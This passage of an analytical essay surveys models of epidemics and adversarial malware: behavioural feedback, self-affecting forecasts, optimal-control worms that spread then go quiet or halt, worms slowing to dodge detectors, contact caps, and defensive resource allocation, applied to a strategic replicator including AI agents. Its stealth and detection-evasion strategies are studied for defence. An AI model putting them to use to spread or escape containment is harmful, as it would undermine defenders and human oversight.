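δc is the number of daily deaths at which people halve transmission, and k sets how sharply they react around that point. While most people are still susceptible, the epidemic stops growing when this divisor equals R0, so deaths level off at about δc(R0 − 1)^(1/k). With R0 = 3, k = 1 and δc = 50 deaths per day in a population of ten million, the plateau is 100 deaths per day. If 1% of infections are fatal, 10,000 people are infected each day, and infecting two thirds of the population would take nearly two years.

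The plateau illustrates the Lucas critique. Each case there causes one new case, so a forecaster using an ordinary model would expect masks that cut transmission by a quarter to lower the reproduction number from 1 to 0.75, and deaths to fall by about 94% over ten rounds of infection. In the model with feedback, the masks reduce R0 from 3 to 2.25, and deaths settle at 50 × 1.25, or about 63 per day. This reduction is worthwhile, but people respond to the added safety by making more contacts, which offsets part of the benefit and returns the reproduction number to 1.

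Delays make the pattern less stable. Weitz and colleagues found that if deaths occur some time after infection, people react to an earlier stage of the epidemic, and waves replace the plateau. The waves grew larger when the average hospital stay before death was lengthened from 7 days to 28. In the model by Arthur and colleagues, hosts also respond to outdated information, which produces cycles and sometimes apparent chaos. They conclude that accurate projections are unlikely under these conditions, though their most erratic results come from a version in which everyone updates in discrete steps, and the continuous-time version is much less erratic.

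COVID-19 data gave the plateau model mixed support. Early forecasts by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which were influential in the United States, had assumed that deaths would fall as quickly as they had risen. Weitz and colleagues looked at 17 states and found asymmetric curves with plateaus and shoulders, as expected if awareness of deaths changes behaviour. But mobile-phone data showed that in most of the states people had begun to move around more before deaths peaked, whereas in the simple model they stay cautious until the peak. Weitz and colleagues could reproduce the observed pattern by adding fatigue and a lasting reduction in risk per contact, for example from masks. They present this as a proof of concept. Because they added both after seeing the mismatch, the explanation would need to be tested on other data.

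### Forecasts that change their own outcome

People also respond to forecasts. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, simulated an SIR epidemic in which people reduce their contacts in response to either current infections or a published forecast of the peak. When people reacted fast enough, responding to current infections lowered the peak by about 8%, and responding to the forecast lowered it by about 12%. The forecast also gave people more time to react, so it could help even when they were too slow for a response to current infections to work.

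Record and Pershing then made the forecast wrong on purpose, scaling it to between 40% and 160% of the calculated value. Exaggerated forecasts lowered the peak further, and understated ones raised it. But Record and Pershing note that trust builds up over a sequence of forecasts, and the public may stop reacting to a forecaster whose predictions never come true.

A forecast can sometimes be accurate even when people react to it. Suppose 30% of people would be infected at the peak if nobody reacted, and each percentage point in the published forecast lowers the real peak by half a point. A forecast of 30% then produces a peak of 15%, and a forecast of 10% produces a peak of 25%. A forecast of 20% produces a peak of 20%, so it comes true even though everybody has acted on it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions, the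 main one being that the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. Finding it requires knowing how people will react, which brings back the identification problem.

### Do behavioural models forecast better?

Forecasts that ignore changes in the hosts' behaviour may overestimate an epidemic. According to *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)*, the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa caused far fewer cases than models had predicted. The models included various official containment measures but not the changes people made on their own. Most COVID-19 forecasters made a similar omission. *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* says that only one of the models used to forecast deaths explicitly assumed that policy would change as the epidemic worsened.

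A fairer test compares different models' forecasts of the same epidemic. In 2022 Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan compared the COVID-19 death projections that research teams had submitted to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Models that projected how people would react tended to do better at long range. The researchers also built a very simple model with this feature, and it was about as accurate as the best submissions up to 20 weeks ahead. However, they designed it with hindsight that the original teams lacked.

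More recently, *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* reports that behavioural models outperformed fixed ones in nearly all the locations it examined. The researchers fitted the models to past epidemics and to synthetic data, where they knew the true parameters and could confirm that leaving out behaviour causes the bias in R0. This is strong evidence that fixed models misrepresent an epidemic in which people respond, but weaker evidence about forecasting, since a model can describe past reactions well and still fail to predict a new one, such as fatigue.

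In *Improving policy design and epidemic response using integrated models of economic choice*, Du, Zahn and colleagues (2025) discuss using such models to choose policies. A model used this way has to predict behaviour under a policy that nobody has tried, and a good record under old policies doesn't guarantee that it can.

### From cautious hosts to an adversary

Much of this theory applies directly to a strategic replicator, whose rates of spread and clearance also depend on the defender's policy. The cause of slow spread would again be hard to identify, because the replicator might be unable to spread faster or might have chosen not to. The defender would need separate evidence about its abilities, much as epidemiologists use data on television viewing or movement. Like human hosts, the replicator could also read published forecasts.

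But people and a hostile replicator want different things from a forecast. In the vaccination game without a saddle point, if the forecaster announces that the replicator will keep to its usual route, the defender chooses the narrow product, so the replicator does better on the new route and the forecast is wrong. If the forecaster announces the new route instead, the defender chooses the broad product and the replicator goes back to the usual one. Publishing a forecast that names a single route therefore makes it wrong, but a forecast of odds can stay correct because it doesn't tell the defender which route the replicator will take. If the replicator takes the usual route with probability 5/12 and the defender uses the narrow product with probability 1/4, neither can gain by changing, and the expected reproduction number is about 1.01.

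The direction of the feedback also differs. Cautious hosts usually make an epidemic smaller, but frightened people can flee and carry the infection with them. *Heterogeneous adaptive behavioral responses may increase epidemic burden* describes another possible exception, in which people respond in different ways. Infected people without symptoms can also make the epidemic larger when others adapt, which is a reason to worry about any replicator that hides. In the ordinary case, though, a model with fixed behaviour and the right R0 predicts too many infections. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* proves this for the class of models it considers. The forecast is then an upper limit, and a defender who prepares for it will have prepared for enough.

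When the replicator is an adversary, the same forecast is closer to a floor. A replicator that can choose its behaviour does at least as well against any given defence, by its own standards, as one that carries on as before, because it can also choose to carry on. The narrow product failed this way in the vaccination game. If the replicator hides instead, case counts could run below the forecast for some time while eradication becomes harder.

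Epidemiologists also know roughly what people want. Most people want to see their friends and avoid falling ill, and researchers can survey them about these preferences. This makes the economists' remedy workable, because a model can treat the preferences as fixed while the policy changes. But a defender may not know a replicator's aims, and a replicator that can plan could have reason to disguise them.

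## How would a replicator spread if it planned against the defender?

A defender who doesn't know a replicator's goal can still assume one and work out the best plan for achieving it. Engineers began doing this for computer malware around 2010, using optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time. In their models, the planner is usually a human attacker who writes the plan into the malware before releasing it, but the calculation would be the same for a replicator that did its own planning.

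### What slow growth costs

Suppose a worm starts on one computer and grows at a rate g, so it has infected e^(gt) hosts after t days. Defenders notice it when it reaches 1,000 hosts, which takes ln(1,000)/g, or about 6.9/g, days. A worm that grows at 0.5 per day gets there in 14 days, and one that grows at 0.1 per day takes 69 days. The slower worm would go unnoticed for almost eight weeks longer, but if a routine software update removes it on day 60, it will have reached only about 400 hosts.

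The attacker's aim determines whether 400 undetected hosts are worth more than 1,000 detected ones. An attacker who wants to use the hosts for as long as possible might count host-days (one host held for one day). If discovery ends the infection at once, the fast worm collects about 2,000 host-days, while the slow one collects about 4,000 before the update. A worm that grew at 0.5 per day and then stopped just short of 1,000 hosts would collect about 48,000 by day 60.

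In practice, defenders need time to organise a clean-up. If they need a week after noticing the worm, the fast worm grows from 1,000 hosts to about 33,000 in that time, while the slow worm would reach only about 2,000.

Staying small can also hurt a replicator if its copies help one another. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models AI agents that gain computing power by hacking. In the model, an attempt is more likely to succeed when more agents collaborate on it, so the population takes off only if it starts above a critical size. Without collaboration there is no critical size, because growth depends only on how capable each agent is. A population that stayed small to hide might therefore never be able to grow.

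### How optimal control finds the best plan

An optimal-control problem has a *state*, such as the number of hosts in each condition, and one or more *controls*, which the planner can set at every moment. Its *objective* is a total over the whole period that the planner wants to maximize. The problem is hard because a plan is a function of time, so there are infinitely many to compare, and each choice changes what is possible later.

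Pontryagin's maximum principle, which Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues developed in the 1950s, turns this into a separate choice at each moment. It attaches a *shadow price* to each kind of host. This is the amount that one more such host would add to the final total if the planner acted optimally from then on. The best plan always chooses the controls that maximise a quantity called the Hamiltonian:

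H = immediate payoff + the sum of (shadow price × rate of change) over all kinds of host

A small invented example shows how this produces a switching rule. An attacker can turn each new host into a quiet copy or a spreading one, and the attack ends at a known deadline. A quiet copy earns one unit per day, so with τ days left its shadow price is τ. A spreading copy earns only 0.3 units per day, because its traffic might reveal the worm, but it also makes on average one more spreading copy per day while hosts are plentiful. Its shadow price is 0.3(e^τ − 1).

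| Days left | Value of a quiet copy | Value of a spreading copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 44.2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The two values are equal a little over two days before the deadline. Until then the attacker should make only spreading copies, and afterwards only quiet ones.

The Hamiltonian contains the attacker's control multiplied by the difference between the two shadow prices, so the control should be as high as possible when the difference is positive and as low as possible when it is negative. A mixture can do as well only when the shadow prices are equal. Control theorists call this difference a *switching function*. If it changes sign only once, the result is a *threshold policy*, which applies one extreme action until a set time and the opposite extreme afterwards.

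### Spreading first and going quiet later

Eshghi, Sarkar and Venkatesh (2015), in *Visibility-Aware Optimal Contagion of Malware Epidemics*, prove that such a policy is optimal in a fuller model, where susceptible hosts run out. A small, fixed share of hosts, G, is under the attacker's direct control. These "germinators" can turn the susceptible hosts they meet, S, into "zombies", Z, which keep spreading the malware, or "passives", P, which don't. The attacker sets u_Z and u_P, the chances that a meeting produces a zombie or a passive, and they can't add up to more than 1:

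dS/dt = −βGS(u_Z + u_P) − γβZS

dZ/dt = βGSu_Z + γβZS

dP/dt = βGSu_P

Here β is the rate at which germinators meet susceptible hosts, and γ measures how quickly zombies spread by comparison. The attacker wants to maximise

J = ∫ [f(Z + P) − g(Z)] dt

from the start of the attack to a deadline T. The function f is the damage done by all the infected hosts, and each additional host adds the same amount or less. The function g is the cost of being visible. It depends only on zombies because the network can't tell which hosts carry the malware, but it can notice the unusual traffic when they spread it.

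The proof works backwards from the deadline. Just before T, a new zombie has no time to infect anyone, so it does the same damage as a passive but adds a penalty for visibility. Passives are the better choice at the end. Eshghi and colleagues show that, going back from there, the preference can change only once. So the germinators make zombies at every opportunity until some time t*, and passives at every opportunity after that. If the penalty for visibility is large enough, t* can be zero.

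The same pattern holds when germinators can also "halt" zombies by turning them into passives. In that version, the attacker should start halting zombies exactly when it stops making them. The pattern also holds when the network reduces contact between hosts as it detects more zombies. In this case, visibility doesn't directly reduce the attacker's payoff, but too many zombies trigger a quarantine that slows the spread.

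This plan is simple for the malware to carry out, because the attacker can calculate t* in advance and program it into the germinators, and the other infected hosts don't need to coordinate.

In simulations where 1% of hosts were germinators, the best fixed mixture of zombies and passives typically scored about 10% less than the optimal plan without halting. Halting added as much as another 10% when it was reliable and zombies spread quickly. Always making zombies or always making passives did worse than the best mixture.

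Errors had a modest effect. When the network's estimate of the share of zombies was off by up to 40%, the damage differed from the calculated optimum by about 5%. When the germinators' clocks were off by up to 30% of t*, the attacker lost 10–15%. Eshghi and colleagues conclude that the risk of such errors wouldn't deter an attacker.

The 10% gain matters little to a forecaster who only wants the total damage, because assuming the best fixed mixture gives nearly the right total. But the timing could badly mislead a forecaster who estimates the epidemic's size from network traffic. After t*, the number of infected hosts grows faster than the number of visible ones, and with halting the visible number can even fall. A defender might then think its own measures were working.

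Stuxnet, a worm built to sabotage centrifuges, is one of the paper's motivating examples, but its designers did roughly the opposite of what the model's attacker does. They worried that the worm was not spreading enough and released a faster, riskier variant, and defenders discovered it after it had left its target area. The model's attacker does not need to make such a correction because it knows the contact rates from the start.

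### When the network plans too

The network in that model follows a fixed rule, which the attacker knows. Khouzani, Sarkar and Altman let both sides plan in *A Dynamic Game Solution to Malware Attack* (2011). In their mobile network, a worm can use an infected device or disable it permanently. A disabled device can't infect others, but if the worm waits too long to disable a device, a patch may remove the worm first.

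The state consists of the shares of devices that are susceptible (S), infected (I) and dead (D), with the rest immune. The network sets q, the share of communication requests that devices accept, and v, the effort it puts into sending out patches. The malware sets k, the rate at which it kills infected devices:

dS/dt = −β₀qIS − β₁ρvS

dI/dt = β₀qIS − πβ₁ρvI − kI

dD/dt = kI

β₀ and β₁ are the contact rates for infection and patching, and ρ is the number of stations distributing patches, relative to the number of devices. The number π runs from 0, when a patch protects only uninfected devices, to 1, when it works equally well on infected ones. The total damage is

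J = ∫ [κ_I·I + κ_D·D + ρv − κ_r·q] dt + K_D·D(T)

The weights κ_I and κ_D are the penalties per unit of time for infected and dead devices, and K_D is the penalty for devices that are dead at the end. Patching uses bandwidth, so it adds the term ρv. The minus sign on q is there because normal communication is valuable.

The network's defence aims to minimise J, which the malware tries to maximise. Khouzani and colleagues prove that this game has a saddle point, so the network loses nothing by committing to a plan first, even if it publishes the plan. In the two-drug example, by contrast, a replicator that learnt the plan could prepare resistant copies. The malware here cannot prepare in a similar way because it only chooses when to kill.

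Both sides can use the same shadow prices because one side's loss is the other's gain. For communication, the switching function is

ψ = (λ_I − λ_S)β₀IS − κ_r

where λ_I and λ_S are the shadow prices of infected and susceptible devices, measured in future damage. Normal communication turns devices from susceptible to infected at the rate β₀IS, and each such change adds λ_I − λ_S to future damage. The network should restrict communication while this cost exceeds κ_r, the value of communicating normally. Khouzani and colleagues prove that ψ falls throughout the outbreak, so it can cross zero only once.

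A similar argument applies to patching. The best defence therefore starts by accepting as little communication as possible and sending out patches at the maximum rate, then drops each measure completely at its own set time. If a measure's drawbacks are too great, that time may be zero, and the network never uses it.

The malware's best plan is equally simple only if the attacker doesn't care about dead devices until the end and patches can't heal infected ones. In that case, the malware should kill nothing until a set time and then kill as fast as it can. Khouzani and colleagues call this "first-amass, then slaughter".

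They also give an example outside this special case, in which 30% of devices are infected at the start. The malware kills from the beginning but stops around the time the network lifts its restrictions. It then infects the devices that have become reachable, and soon resumes killing. The malware doesn't need to detect that the restrictions have ended, because its author can calculate the date in advance. An epidemic model with a constant death rate can't represent this pause in killing.

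Under the two-phase defence, total damage rose by less than 9% in simulations where devices' clocks were wrong by up to half the length of the outbreak. Khouzani and colleagues also report that this defence reduces damage by "220% to 270%" compared with the best constant one. A positive total can't fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean the constant defence allowed between two and four times as much damage.

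This malware can't choose how fast to spread. In *Maximum Damage Malware Attack in Mobile Wireless Networks*, by the same researchers, the malware can also vary its transmission range and how often it looks for new hosts, but the network doesn't plan a response. In *Maximum Damage Battery Depletion Attack in Mobile Sensor Networks*, Khouzani and Sarkar point out that spreading faster makes malware easier to detect and drains the batteries of the devices it needs. Eshghi and colleagues leave for later work the game between a worm that can go quiet and a network that can patch.

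### Worms that slow down on purpose

In *Self-disciplinary worms and countermeasures*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2010) treat a worm's speed as a move in a game. Most earlier researchers had assumed that a worm always spreads as fast as it can, but the Atak worm slowed down to avoid detection. Yu and colleagues study worms that adjust how they spread so they are less likely to be caught and can eventually infect more computers. They show that detectors based on the volume and variance of traffic are ineffective against such worms.

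They then model the contest between the person spreading the worm and the defender, and conclude that the defender needs to combine several countermeasures, such as detection and forensic analysis of traffic records. An earlier paper, *Self-adaptive Worms and Countermeasures* (2006), reached the same conclusion.

One detector may not be enough. If it reacts only when the worm spreads above a certain speed, the worm can stay just below that speed indefinitely. The defender needs a second measure that doesn't become weaker when the worm slows down.

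### A limit that works at any speed

In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi propose limiting the total number of different addresses each computer may contact over several weeks, regardless of how quickly it contacts them.

Their main example is Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours in July 2001. They model it as a worm that picks internet addresses at random. There were 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses, and about 360,000 of them belonged to vulnerable machines. A random contact therefore found a vulnerable machine with probability

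p = 360,000/2³² ≈ 1/11,930

If each infected machine can make at most M contacts, it infects an average of at most Mp others. Early in an outbreak, when nearly all vulnerable machines are still uninfected, each infected machine does this independently of the rest. Mathematicians call this a branching process, and it is certain to die out if the average is no more than 1. So the worm dies out if

M ≤ 1/p ≈ 11,930

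This condition doesn't depend on speed. With Code Red's 360,000 targets, each machine infected by the worm that grows at 0.5 per day would need to make about 6,000 contacts per day, and each machine infected by the worm that grows at 0.1 would need to make about 1,200. If each machine is capped at 10,000 contacts, those infected by the faster worm reach the cap in less than two days and those infected by the slower one in a little over eight. In both cases, each infected machine has infected an average of 0.84 others by then.

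Limiting the rate of contacts would be much less effective. Sellke and colleagues describe an existing scheme that allows one contact per second. If a worm like Code Red stayed just below this limit, each infected machine could still infect about seven new ones per day.

In the proposed system, a computer that reaches the cap goes offline until someone has checked it thoroughly. At the end of each period, which might last a month, the defenders check every computer and reset the counters. With 10 machines infected at the start and a cap of 10,000, the total number infected stays below 360 with 99% probability. With a cap of 5,000, it stays at or below 27 with 95% probability. A thousand simulated outbreaks with the higher cap closely matched the theory.

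Sellke and colleagues also checked whether the cap would disrupt ordinary work. Over 30 days, 97% of 1,645 computers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory contacted fewer than 100 different addresses each. The busiest contacted about 4,000, so a cap of 5,000 would not have affected any of them.

The derivation fails if the worm stops choosing addresses at random. With a cap of 10,000, a worm that finds vulnerable machines just 20% more often than chance can infect more than one new machine per infected one. With a cap of 5,000, it has to find them about 2.4 times as often as chance. A worm that knows which addresses are likely to be vulnerable could easily do this, and the experimental worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) goes further by investigating each target and then planning its attack. The condition M ≤ 1/p still holds if p is the worm's true success rate,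 but the replicator can then raise p, and the defender may not know its value. The later journal version of *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* extends the model to worms that favour some addresses over others.

The cap also depends on each monthly inspection catching the worm. If one misses it, the machine can make another 10,000 contacts, which raises the average number of infections it causes to nearly 1.7.

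Sellke and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme may need universal deployment to be most effective. Suppose a few machines have no cap, but defenders clean them after a month. A worm making one contact per second would infect about 217 others from each of these machines, so one uncapped machine in about 1,300 would be enough for it to spread. The worm that grows at 0.1 per day would infect only three others from each, and would need about one uncapped machine in 13 to spread. Under partial deployment, a worm therefore does better by spreading fast, so a detector that reacts to speed can help.

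### What the models leave out

These models assume random mixing. Khouzani and colleagues tested that assumption by simulating their game with movement data from a 2005 conference, where people who had just met were likely to meet again soon. The damage was lower than the equations predicted at every initial infection level they tried. This is reassuring for a defender, but the malware in the simulation could not choose whom to contact.

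Modelling each connection separately quickly becomes impractical. In a network of 30 computers, a defender who decides at each moment whether to act on each one has more than a billion combinations to choose from. *Tractable Defense against Advanced Persistent Threats in Networked Settings* (2026), which studies long-term intruders on an explicit network, leaves the search through this exponentially large set for future work.

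The attacker in the model by Eshghi and colleagues also knows the contact rates and the deadline. The simulations test errors in clocks and in the defender's estimates, but not what happens if the attacker gets the deadline wrong. In the example with quiet and spreading copies, an attacker who expects a patch on day 10 switches from spreading openly to quiet copies at about day 8. A patch on day 7 would arrive before that switch. If the patch were equally likely to arrive on any day, whatever the worm did, the attacker would have no reason to prefer one day for the switch over another while hosts remained plentiful. Unpredictable patching dates could therefore remove much of the benefit of planning.

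Khouzani and colleagues fix both sides' plans at the start, reasoning that neither side could easily track the exact state of the network. A replicator whose copies reported back might know enough to revise its plan. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks, though on a system unrelated to epidemics. In one numerical example, the attack that used live information did more damage than the best fixed attack.

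Defenders can benefit from revising their plans too. In *Cyber Risk Management and Mitigation via Controlled Stochastic SIS Dynamics* (2025), the best level of precaution depends strongly on how much of the network is currently infected.

Simple threshold rules can also fail when behaviour responds to the epidemic. *Optimal Control of Behavioral-Feedback SIR Epidemic Model* (2025) examines a rule that does nothing until infections reach a permitted ceiling and then holds them there. In one case, raising the ceiling from 11% to 15.4% increased the total cost from 47.7 to 51.4. The plan for the 11% ceiling was still allowed under the higher one, so the rule was not optimal at 15.4%. The paper finds that the rule remains optimal in many practically relevant cases, but the counterexample shows that the single switch in the malware models has to be proved for each model.

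In most other recent work, someone other than the replicator does the planning. In *Internet malware propagation* (2026), only the defender optimises, and the best plan puts 11% of its effort into prevention and 89% into treating infected devices. *Epidemic Control using Stackelberg Mean Field Game with Budget Constraint* (2026) models a leader-follower game between a regulator and the public. Attackers do adapt in *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (2025), where more successful strategies become more common, but they evolve or learn without looking ahead.

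Hossain, Calboreanu and Wilson (2026), in *GTI-mSEMP Framework*, come closer to the malware games. In their model, the chance that an attack gets through depends on how much each side invests at that point in the network:

p = a/(a + 5d + 0.02)

Here a is the attacker's investment and d is the defender's. If both invest 0.1, the chance is 16%. If the attacker raises its investment to 0.9 and the defender stays at 0.1, the chance rises to 63%. Hossain and colleagues describe the attacker as rational and able to move instantly to weak points, but they set its investments by hand in each of their three scenarios. They also run a version in which the defender moves resources towards the parts of the network with the most infections, without giving a rule for how the attacker would respond.

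## Where should defences go when the replicator chooses its targets?

The malware in these models chooses when to spread, kill or go quiet, but it infects whichever hosts it happens to meet. If a replicator can also choose its targets, the defender must also decide where to put limited protection. Much of the theory comes from terrorism research done after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but it applies to any attacker that can compare targets before it acts.

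### Two sites and ten units of defence

The best place for a defence depends on whether chance or an adversary picks the target. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) solves both versions of the problem. The defender should concentrate resources where they prevent the most expected damage if chance picks the target, but spread them to reduce the loss at the most vulnerable site if an adversary does.

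Suppose an attack would cause a loss of 100 at site A or 80 at site B. The sites could be two cities or two groups of computers. The defender has ten units of protection, each of which prevents 6 of the loss at A or 4 of the loss at B. If a single attack is equally likely to hit either site, each unit reduces the expected loss by 3 at A or 2 at B, so all ten should go to A. The expected loss is then (40 + 80)/2 = 60. But an adversary who sees this plan will attack B, where the loss is 80. If the defender moves four units to B, the loss is 64 whichever site is attacked.

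| Units at A and B | Loss at A | Loss at B | Expected loss at equal odds | Loss if an adversary chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 100 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| 10 and 0 | 40 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| 6 and 4 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 5.6 and 4.4 (in proportion to value) | 67 | 62 | 64 | 67 |

The last row follows what Golany and colleagues describe as common practice, and it is not the best plan against either threat.

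Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, give the rule behind the split of six and four. Let θ be the largest loss that the defender will leave at any site. A site that could lose b, and where each unit prevents a, needs (b − θ)/a units to bring its loss down to θ. The defender lowers θ until the budget runs out:

(100 − θ)/6 + (80 − θ)/4 = 10, so θ = 64

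A third site that could lose only 50 would get nothing, because its loss is already below 64. Spreading the budget can therefore still leave some sites with none of it.

The adversary's best plan is to attack A with probability 40% and B with probability 60%. A unit of protection then prevents an average loss of 2.4 at either site, so the defender can't gain by moving protection from one to the other. B is worth less than A but is the more likely target because protection works less well there. The adversary's and defender's plans form a saddle point, so the defender loses nothing by announcing its own.

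A defender may not know which kind of threat it faces. Putting everything at A gives a loss of 60 against chance and 80 against an adversary, while the split gives a loss of 64 either way. The split is better whenever the probability of facing an adversary is above 20%, and no division in between beats both plans. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) found a similar asymmetry in a larger model. Wrongly planning for a strategic attacker generally led to a smaller loss than the opposite mistake, even when the attacker was much more likely than not to be non-strategic. But the model assumes that the defender knows how likely a non-strategic attacker is to hit each target, and that both sides value each target equally.

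Their data cover 47 urban areas in the United States. The actual spending is hard to derive from either rule. New York received $47 million in federal security grants in the 2004 fiscal year, and its estimated property loss from terrorism was $413 million. Fresno received $7 million, and its estimated loss was $0.2 million.

If all protection is of one kind, a defender whose budget grows only has to add to what is already there. With 15 units, for example, the best split between A and B is eight and seven. With two kinds of protection, the defender may also have to move units it has already placed. In an example from the 2012 paper by Golany and colleagues, the defender's only unit goes to the more valuable of two sites. When two units of a second kind become available, the defender does best to put both at that site and move the original unit to the other, which cuts the worst loss from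 1 to 0.4. If the defender can't move the original unit, the worst loss is at least 0.68.

### Can experts put a probability on an attack?

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for systems such as nuclear reactors. They estimate how likely each kind of failure is and how much damage it would do. The US Department of Homeland Security applied the method to terrorism, using a formula with three factors:

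risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × damage if it does

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defended this approach, arguing that expected damage is a useful first indicator of risk. It argued that every probability depends on what the assessor knows, for terrorists as for reactors. An expert who thinks attackers avoid guarded targets can account for that in the estimate. The paper also said that no single method was likely to be enough.

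Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that an attacker, unlike a reactor, may respond to the assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work. It would then choose the third, making the ranking wrong. A less confident attacker might instead try whatever the experts think is most likely to succeed. In that case any ranking would come true, even a random one.

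Secrecy doesn't remove the problem, because the attacker can do research too. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker with two plans, A and B, perhaps against two ports. Both sides initially think A has a 30% chance of working and B a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either port.

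The standard analysis predicts an attack on B and recommends protecting B heavily. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it learns B will work and attacks B. Otherwise it tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The table gives the expected deaths in this case and two others. In the last row, the attacker can investigate both plans and prefers A if both would work.

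| What the attacker can find out | B protected heavily | Both protected lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting B heavily is right only if the attacker learns nothing useful. The forecast of 60,000 deaths is too low by a factor of three in the second row and almost six in the third. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out could protect both ports, the plan with the fewest deaths in the worst case. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of *robust* decision.

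The chance of a successful attack is 72% when the attacker can investigate both plans, compared with 60% when it knows nothing. They also suggest that the risk is lowest in the first case because the attacker will call off attacks that can't work, but these figures don't support that. The attacker does stay at home 28% of the time, but every attack it makes succeeds. Its research helps the defender here only if failed attacks also do harm.

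Records of past attacks can be just as misleading. In another of their invented examples, 46% of type A attacks have succeeded and only 11% of type B, so it seems obvious that the defender should guard against type A. But elite attackers made most of the type A attacks and ordinary ones made nearly all of the type B attacks:

| | Type A succeeded | Type B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 | 10 of 11 |
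| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 | 100 of 1,000 |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 | 110 of 1,011 |

In each group, type B attacks succeed about twice as often as type A attacks. If better defences made all 1,100 type A attackers switch to type B, and each group's success rates stayed the same, those attackers would succeed about 919 times instead of 505. The elite group's type B rate is based on only 11 attacks, so a real analyst who had this breakdown would still be unsure of that rate.

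The chance that an attack succeeds also depends on the attacker's patience. An attacker that waits for very favourable conditions will attack less often than one that strikes at the first reasonable chance, but each attack will be more likely to succeed. A replicator that can lie dormant may be able to wait a long time.

Probabilities may still be useful against an adversary. Brown and Cox use them throughout and accept that one can model what an attacker may learn, but they reject treating the probability of an attack as an input that experts can supply before anyone has chosen a defence. Ezell and colleagues could correctly reply that an expert's estimate may be conditional on the defence, but the expert would then have to make a new estimate for every plan under consideration, and would need some account of how the attacker decides.

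### Modelling the attacker's choice

In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua offer a way to make those estimates. The defender models the attacker's decision as the attacker might see it, using ranges for values the defender doesn't know, such as how much the attacker wants each outcome. The defender then works out the attacker's best choice across those ranges. If attacking A is the best choice in 30% of the cases, weighted by how plausible they are, the probability of an attack on A is 30%.

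One of their examples concerns undercover marshals on aircraft. The defender values each outcome on a scale where the best is worth 100. Having marshals is worth 72 if terrorists attempt a hijacking and 80 if they don't. Having no marshals is worth 28 if they attempt one and 100 if they don't. Marshals are the better choice if the probability of an attempt is above about 31%. To estimate that probability, the defender considers two kinds of attacker, one of which can analyse the defender's decision.

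This leads to a regress. The attacker's choice depends on what it expects the defender to do, which depends on what it thinks the defender expects of it, and so on. Game theorists usually stop the regress by assuming that the two sides know each other's aims and beliefs, or at least agree on how likely each possibility is. Rios and Rios Insua think this is unrealistic when both sides are hiding information. Their defender models each level of expectations for as long as it has any relevant information. It then uses a deliberately vague probability distribution for the next level and checks whether changing that distribution changes the answer.

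The two-site example shows the possible gain and the risk of this approach. Suppose the attacker values damage at A w times as much as the same damage at B, and the defender thinks w is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 2.5. If the defender puts eight units at A and two at B, the loss is 52 if A is attacked and 72 if B is. The attacker chooses A if 52w is more than 72, which has a 56% probability, so the expected loss is about 61. This is better than the guaranteed 64 from the even-handed split, and no other division into whole units does as well. But if the defender has misjudged the attacker and it values damage at both sites equally, it attacks B and the loss is 72.

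If the defender doesn't know the replicator's aims, the range for w might have to be so wide or so arbitrary that accepting 64 would be better.

### Where does the infection enter?

So far we have assumed that an attack on one site leaves the other unharmed. On a network, damage spreads along the links, and some entry points are much more valuable to an attacker than others.

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared random failures with targeted attacks. In many real networks, a few hubs have a great many links and most nodes have only a few. Removing a random 2.5% of the nodes from a map of the internet hardly changed the average distance between the remaining nodes, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. Random failures rarely hit hubs because there are so few of them, but an attacker who knows the map can target them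 directly.

Their attacker removes nodes instead of infecting them. An infection spreads through the hubs, so it needs them to keep working. In a star network of 11 computers, ten are linked only to a central hub. Suppose an infection spreads along every link unless it meets an immune computer. If no computer is immune, it reaches all 11 from any starting point. If the hub is immune, the infection can't get beyond the first computer, whether the attacker chose that computer or hit it by chance. Making one of the outer computers immune instead would leave the other ten exposed.

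Goyal and Vigier (2014), in *Attack, defence and contagion in networks*, study a defender who can design the network as well as protect it. The defender moves first. The adversary then chooses where to attack and, if it captures a node, where to spread from there. In many circumstances, the best design is a star with all the protection at the hub.

Defending a single hub makes the whole network depend on one defence, so it is not always best. Goyal and Vigier find that several hubs, or several separate networks, can do better, depending on how attack and defence resources determine the winner of a fight, how much of each there is, and how a network's value grows with its size.

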